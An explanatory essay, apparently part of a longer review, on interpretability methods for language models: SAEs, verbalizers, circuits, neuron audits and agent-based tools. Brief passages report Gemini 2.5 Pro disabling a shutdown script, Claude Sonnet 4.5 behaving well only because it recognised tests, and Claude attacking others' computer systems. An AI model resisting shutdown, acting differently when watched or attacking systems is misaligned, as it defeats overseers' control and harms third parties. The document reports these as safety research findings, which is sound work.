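Nobody can copy a brain, return it to an earlier state or record all of it, so neuroscientists gain a lot from a model that predicts its activity. Wang and colleagues could keep experimenting on their model of a mouse's brain activity after the mouse was no longer available, and TRIBE v2 lets researchers try out a study before paying for scanner time. AI researchers, by contrast, can run and edit Llama itself, so a meta-model that perfectly predicted its activations would mostly give them numbers they could have computed directly.

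Prediction can still save compute, as in He and Jiralerspong's forecasts of answers that the target network hasn't written yet. Otherwise, a meta-model has to provide something that running the target doesn't. GLP provides a prior over activations and internal units that can serve as features, while a verbalizer provides a readable summary.

Full access removes some of neuroscience's problems. Activations contain no measurement noise, and researchers don't lose track of neurons between recordings. But models with different hidden states can still make the same predictions, as the two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B did even though one of them wrote almost entirely false statements. Researchers also still need simple baselines, and they need clean splits between training and test data because tokens from the same document have related activations, as neighbouring moments in a brain recording do.

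### Features of the activations or features of the model?

Most meta-models make little use of full access, because they are trained on recorded activations and not on what the target network does with them afterwards. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, consider this a basic mistake. They distinguish features of the activations, which help summarise the patterns in a layer, from features of the model, which the network's computations use. They argue that studying a layer in isolation will probably reveal features of the activations rather than features of the model.

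One of their examples is a small network that computes x². It has ten hidden neurons, and neuron i outputs

h_i = ReLU(a_i · x + b_i)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a_i and b_i are learned constants. The network's output is a weighted sum of the ten neurons, y = w · h, which training has brought close to x². The output depends on only one direction in activation space, w. An SAE trained on h will find several directions, but probably not w, because nothing in the activations distinguishes w from other directions.

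Squared error also doesn't reliably show which reconstruction better preserves the output. Let w have length 1, and suppose one reconstruction of h is off by 1 perpendicular to w, while another is off by 0.5 along w. The first gives exactly the right output and the second is wrong by 0.5, but the second has the lower squared error, at 0.25 compared with 1.

An SAE can also divide concepts differently from the network. Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE could represent a red square with two active features, "red" and "square", or with one, "red square". Its training favours fewer active features, so it will learn "red square". Finally, activations contain information that the network does not use. If two inputs always fall on a complicated curve, the activations will reflect the curve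 even if the network treats the inputs as unrelated.

The Apollo researchers were thinking mainly of SAEs, but most of this applies to meta-models too. GLP and NLAs both minimise squared error on activations, so their losses weight directions the network doesn't use as heavily as those it does. A verbalizer might correctly report that a passage sounds like a 1990s newspaper even if the target model makes no use of that fact. The problem with colours and shapes is less serious for verbalizers, since an English description can mention red and square separately, but the description still won't show whether the network represents them separately.

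SAEs find apparently meaningful features even in random networks, which supports the argument because these networks have no learned computation for the features to be part of. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that the usual scores for SAE features don't separate trained networks from random ones.

Several readers replied that researchers can test a feature by changing it and watching the output. The Apollo researchers accept that this gives some evidence, but a direction that is only close to the right one would also pass this test. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that interventions can also mislead in another way, because changing part of an activation can have exactly the expected effect by switching on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

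Another reader argued that interpretability is a kind of translation, so it is useful to know that a network represents red squares even if it handles colour and shape separately. The Apollo researchers answer that one could defend raw neurons in the same way, since they contain all the same information with no error. The reader seems right about monitoring, where the aim is to learn what information is present, but not about predicting the effects of interventions. Someone who wants to remove "red", for example, needs to know that later layers read colour separately from shape.

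The Apollo researchers call their examples suggestive, not decisive, and recommend using more information about the network when choosing features. In the example with x², this is easy, because the derivative of the output with respect to the hidden activations is

∂y/∂h = w

The Jacobian lens applies a similar idea to language models. It uses a layer's average effect on the output to read off which words an activation favours. Murphy and Brostow used the same average effect to compare models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the lens that groups similar activations, fits a separate average to each group, and learns to discard groups that give poor results. This version was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. In another Anthropic update, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) found that a feature's connections to later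 parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour.

These methods use the network's weights as well as its activations, whereas GLP is trained only on activations. But weights alone aren't enough to judge whether a network is safe. One reader of the Apollo post pointed out that someone could know everything about how a classifier separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are.

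### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic analysis is at its best in studies like Lindsey and colleagues' work on the carrot couplet, which identified a few components and changed the couplet's ending by intervening on them. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that such circuits are becoming simpler and better tested. In 2022, researchers traced how a small language model works out which of two people in a sentence should receive something. The circuit they found included more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, but none of the feedforward layers. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

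Gao's team also used a stricter test of whether a circuit is sufficient. Researchers usually test this by replacing the activation of everything outside the circuit with an average and checking whether the behaviour survives. If the average comes from prompts for the same task, it still contains whatever those prompts have in common, which may help produce the behaviour. Gao's team avoided this by averaging over the whole range of pretraining text. The comparison is weaker because the team trained new models with very few connections, while the 2022 circuit came from an existing model. Gao thinks the method could be extended to existing models, but accepts that it can't scale to the largest ones. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits.

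SAEs have a more disappointing record. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them, hoping they would make any activation readable. The team mostly measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with a given number of active features. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) concludes that they learned little this way, because nobody knew how much accuracy was enough.

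Nanda and colleagues learned more from practical tests. Probes built on a few SAE features mostly did not hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, although the researchers had expected them to. SAEs also did poorly at removing unwanted knowledge from a model. They were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features for whether a model recognises the person or place in a question. The researchers now recommend SAEs for open-ended exploration, and a purpose-built dataset when the researcher already knows what to study. They reduced their own work on SAEs accordingly.

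The same advice could apply to NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' best example, finding the bug that made Claude reply in foreign languages, came from this kind of exploration. NLAs are also trained on reconstruction, so FVE could mislead their developers just as reconstruction scores misled SAE researchers.

### Two views of what interpretability is for

DeepMind changed its interpretability strategy partly because of its experience with SAEs. Nanda and colleagues call the new strategy pragmatic interpretability. They advise researchers to start with a problem that matters for safety, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even after a user had asked it to allow the shutdown. Nanda and colleagues read the model's written reasoning and found, without needing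 to examine any activations, that the model was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority. Once they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, Gemini always complied.

Some simple methods need activations. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that it never misbehaved on the company's existing alignment tests, largely because it could tell they were tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this much simpler technique.

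Gao wants to understand networks completely and compares this to debugging software. A programmer who adds print statements learns a little from each run and can easily form the wrong picture, while a debugger may expose several false assumptions at once. Understanding is also more likely to carry over to future models, or at least to give a warning when a safety method stops working. Nanda and colleagues object that interesting research can go on for months without producing anything useful, and that researchers need some outside check. Gao replies that ambitious research has good checks too. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests Gao's colleagues can devise, so there is plenty of room to measure progress.

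A zero could also mean that the goal is out of reach. One reader of Gao's post argued that a person can't hold all the detail of a large network in mind, and can't be sure of any single answer without ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. When researchers remove a component, other parts of the network also partly compensate, which makes the component look less important than it is. But another reader warned that if developers take the pragmatic approach, find a signal of bad behaviour and select models that don't show it, they may end up with models that hide the signal. Knowing why the behaviour occurs would give them a better chance of removing it.

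In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Steinhardt offered end-to-end training partly as an alternative to both views. Verbalizers don't fit neatly into either view. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that NLAs fail by both standards, because nobody can trace a statement to the part of the activation that produced it, and the statement may be a hallucination. This is a little harsh, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an edited description to change Claude's rhyme, which shows that an NLA can support interventions, though unreliably.

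Anthropic, which did much of the best-known work on circuits, has also moved towards the pragmatic view. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team once focused mainly on reverse-engineering models completely, but now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that Claude has misbehaved in real situations, including by attacking other people's computer systems, and investigators want to know what it was "thinking". Both are reasons to read activations directly, with probes, lenses or verbalizers.

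### Are single neurons readable after all?

Ambitious interpretability would be much easier if researchers didn't have to find a network's components first. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that they don't need to. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped develop early methods for studying neurons at OpenAI, rejects superposition as the explanation for the confusing neurons that led researchers to SAEs.

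One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, became famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that they share. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer seemed interpretable, but Cammarata blames this on flaws in the architecture. After the network was retrained with standard improvements, at the same size and on the same data, Cammarata judged 99% to 100% of those neurons to be easily interpretable. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, so that one might respond to many kinds of car. Under superposition, they would have been expected to respond to unrelated things instead.

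Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models, estimating from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata proposes that most odd combinations of jobs arise because neurons branch out from an original meaning during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes.

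Neurons do have one clear advantage over the entries of the residual stream, which have no fixed meaning. The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so individual neurons are real units of its computation. In most recent language models, a neuron's activation is

n = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the layer's input, and g and u are two learned vectors. If g · x = 3 and u · x = 2, then n is about 5.7. If g · x = −3 and u · x is still 2, n is about −0.3. The first factor therefore works like a gate that is nearly closed for much of the input.

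In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. It tests these ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on every run, Qwen's loss rose by 2.9%. This means that a small share of strong activations accounts for most of the model's performance at any one time. Qwen couldn't necessarily do without 92.2% of its neurons, because different neurons are weak on different tokens. If the original loss were 2, the increase would be 0.058, close to the 0.051 that GLP's repair added to Llama's loss.

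AI agents then studied individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also helped it write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues reported something similar for SAE features, but they had to train a MAEM first.

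In the most demanding test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which raised Qwen's loss, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a language model had guessed from the description. They scored the result by how much of the damage it repaired:

recovery = (L_removed − L_guessed) / (L_removed − L_best)

L_best is the lowest loss that this kind of replacement could achieve. If removing the neuron gave a loss of 2.10 and the best replacement gave 2.00, the reported recovery of 73% would mean a loss of 2.027. This measurement is a version of the test Gao recommends for features. But a complete explanation would have to replace many neurons at once, and the errors might add up.

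An earlier result fits Goodfire's claim. When Luo and colleagues looked for the single unit that best tracked a concept, Llama's own neurons did better than SAE features, though GLP's units did better than both. But understanding each neuron isn't necessarily enough to understand the network. In the network that computes x², each neuron has a simple description, such as "active when x is above 3", but x² appears only in their weighted sum. Tigges and colleagues partly address this by tracing which other components activate a neuron and which ones use its output.

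Other researchers gave Cammarata's essay a mixed reception. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objects that the essay gives the public too optimistic a view of the field. Both spoke before the November paper, which addresses Potts's objection better than Hilton's. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Goodfire has held talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership.

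The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes a more specific criticism, about the texts behind the results. It points out that safety researchers care most about unexpected behaviour, so a description needs to work on unusual input. It suggests testing neurons on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, on system prompts and on attempts to trick the model. The same tests would be worth running on meta-models, which also learn mainly from ordinary text.

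### Can AI agents do the work?

Goodfire's agents show that mechanistic analysis no longer needs people to describe individual neurons. An old complaint about the method is that it takes too many people. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons in its feedforward layers, so at ten minutes each, one person would need nearly 40 working years to describe them all. Agents will also have to choose well which interactions to study, because the same network has about 100 billion pairs of neurons.

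Agents can replace some trained meta-models too. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, suspect that SAEs and oracles work like a lossy database, in which training compresses a large collection of activations and discards some of what was there. Their alternative, HARP, keeps the collection and lets an agent search it. For Gemma-2-9B, they stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, along with the text around each one. HARP never receives the text behind the activation it has to explain. To find the main concepts in an activation, it does the following:

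1. It retrieves the stored activations most similar to the target and reads the text around them.
2. It guesses a theme, such as music, and averages the activations that fit to get a direction for that theme.
3. It subtracts the part of the target that lies along this direction.
4. It searches again with what is left, which may bring up a different theme, such as song charts.

On two sets of documents, HARP's lists covered more of the main concepts than lists from a published SAE or activation oracle. The table gives the results of other tests, with AUC in the first two rows. Closely related guesses, such as "music" for "song", also count toward the score for secret words.

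| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a given concept | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| The same, against closely related text only | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Naming a secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Detecting which gender a model assumes | 94% | 91% | 72% |

These are strong results for a system that needed no training and used GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, as its agent. For secret words, HARP came close to the oracle's performance with only one search. Balasubramanian and Feizi take this as evidence that the oracle mostly retrieves patterns from its training data.

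The title is too strong, however. To detect a given concept, HARP's agent writes 25 pairs of similar sentences, with and without the concept, and subtracts the average activations of one set from those of the other. It used the same procedure for gender. Those two wins are therefore evidence that simple probes work well, but not much evidence about retrieval. HARP also did badly on summaries of laws until the researchers added legal documents to the collection. Adding documents is much easier than retraining an oracle, but someone has to notice that they are missing. HARP can't represent concepts that no single direction or small group of directions captures, and each question takes more compute than asking an oracle. Balasubramanian and Feizi didn't test NLAs.

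The oracle's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.76 when the alternatives were closely related. Goodfire's 95% came from a comparison with random text, so it might also fall against closely related alternatives.

Agents can also explain behaviour by experimenting, without looking inside the network. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that searches a model's answers for unexpected behaviour and then edits the prompt to find the cause. Each investigation involves 5 to 15 experiments. In one investigation, Google's Gemma made a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

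Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test interpretability tools, since the outcomes had been measured. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some versions of the test, it could also use an oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, even though the researchers tried hard to get better use out of the tools.

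The tools sometimes helped. In the coding example, the NLA's output described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the parameter names. But other outputs omitted the relevant fact or misled the predictor. They usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never how the feature led to the behaviour.

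This weakens the case for learning causes by reading activations, whether with SAEs or verbalizers. Karvonen and colleagues note that the behaviours they tested were fairly simple, and that auditors often want to know what a model believed, which no prompt edit reveals directly. They still advise treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive until someone has tested them experimentally. Their test didn't cover circuit tracing or changes to activations, so it doesn't show that those methods would do better.

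Agents have therefore removed much of the labour, but it is still hard to know when an explanation is right. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on measured outcomes and don't treat their own agents' written explanations as ground truth, because many probably leave out details or are partly wrong. HARP returns the probes it built and a record of every step, so people can check its work without trusting the agent.

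### Using the approaches together

A natural approach is to generate explanations with a meta-model and test them with interventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when they used attribution graphs to check their NLA's explanation of the rigged calculator. Agents could now run many such checks.

The results of such experiments could also become training data. Steinhardt's programme needs many examples of what interventions do, and CHIVE automatically produces such examples for prompt edits. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model to predict how editing a prompt would change their own behaviour. Both models became much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change an answer, although their training included no examples with hints. The models worked from transcripts, not activations. Training a verbalizer on the same kind of data would be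 a direct way to teach it about causes, and would show whether activations provide useful information that the transcript doesn't.

Developers could also change the loss so that it reflects what the target uses. If J is the average effect of a layer's activations on the final layer, as in the Jacobian lens, an NLA could minimise

‖J(h − R(z))‖²

in place of ‖h − R(z)‖². In the network that computes x², J would be w, so errors in the nine unused directions would cost nothing. An average can miss a direction that the target uses only rarely, and rare uses may matter most to an auditor. Huang and colleagues also found that the concepts of SAEs trained to preserve a model's outputs stopped becoming more interpretable with more data, so this change alone might not be enough.

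GLP could help mechanistic analysis in turn. Removing a neuron or swapping part of an activation often produces a state that the network would never reach by itself, and the network's response may be poor evidence of how it normally works. GLP's loss gives a rough measure of how unusual the new state is, as Hinjos and Urcelay found with steered proteins. Researchers could use it to discard the interventions that produce the most unusual states before drawing conclusions from the rest.
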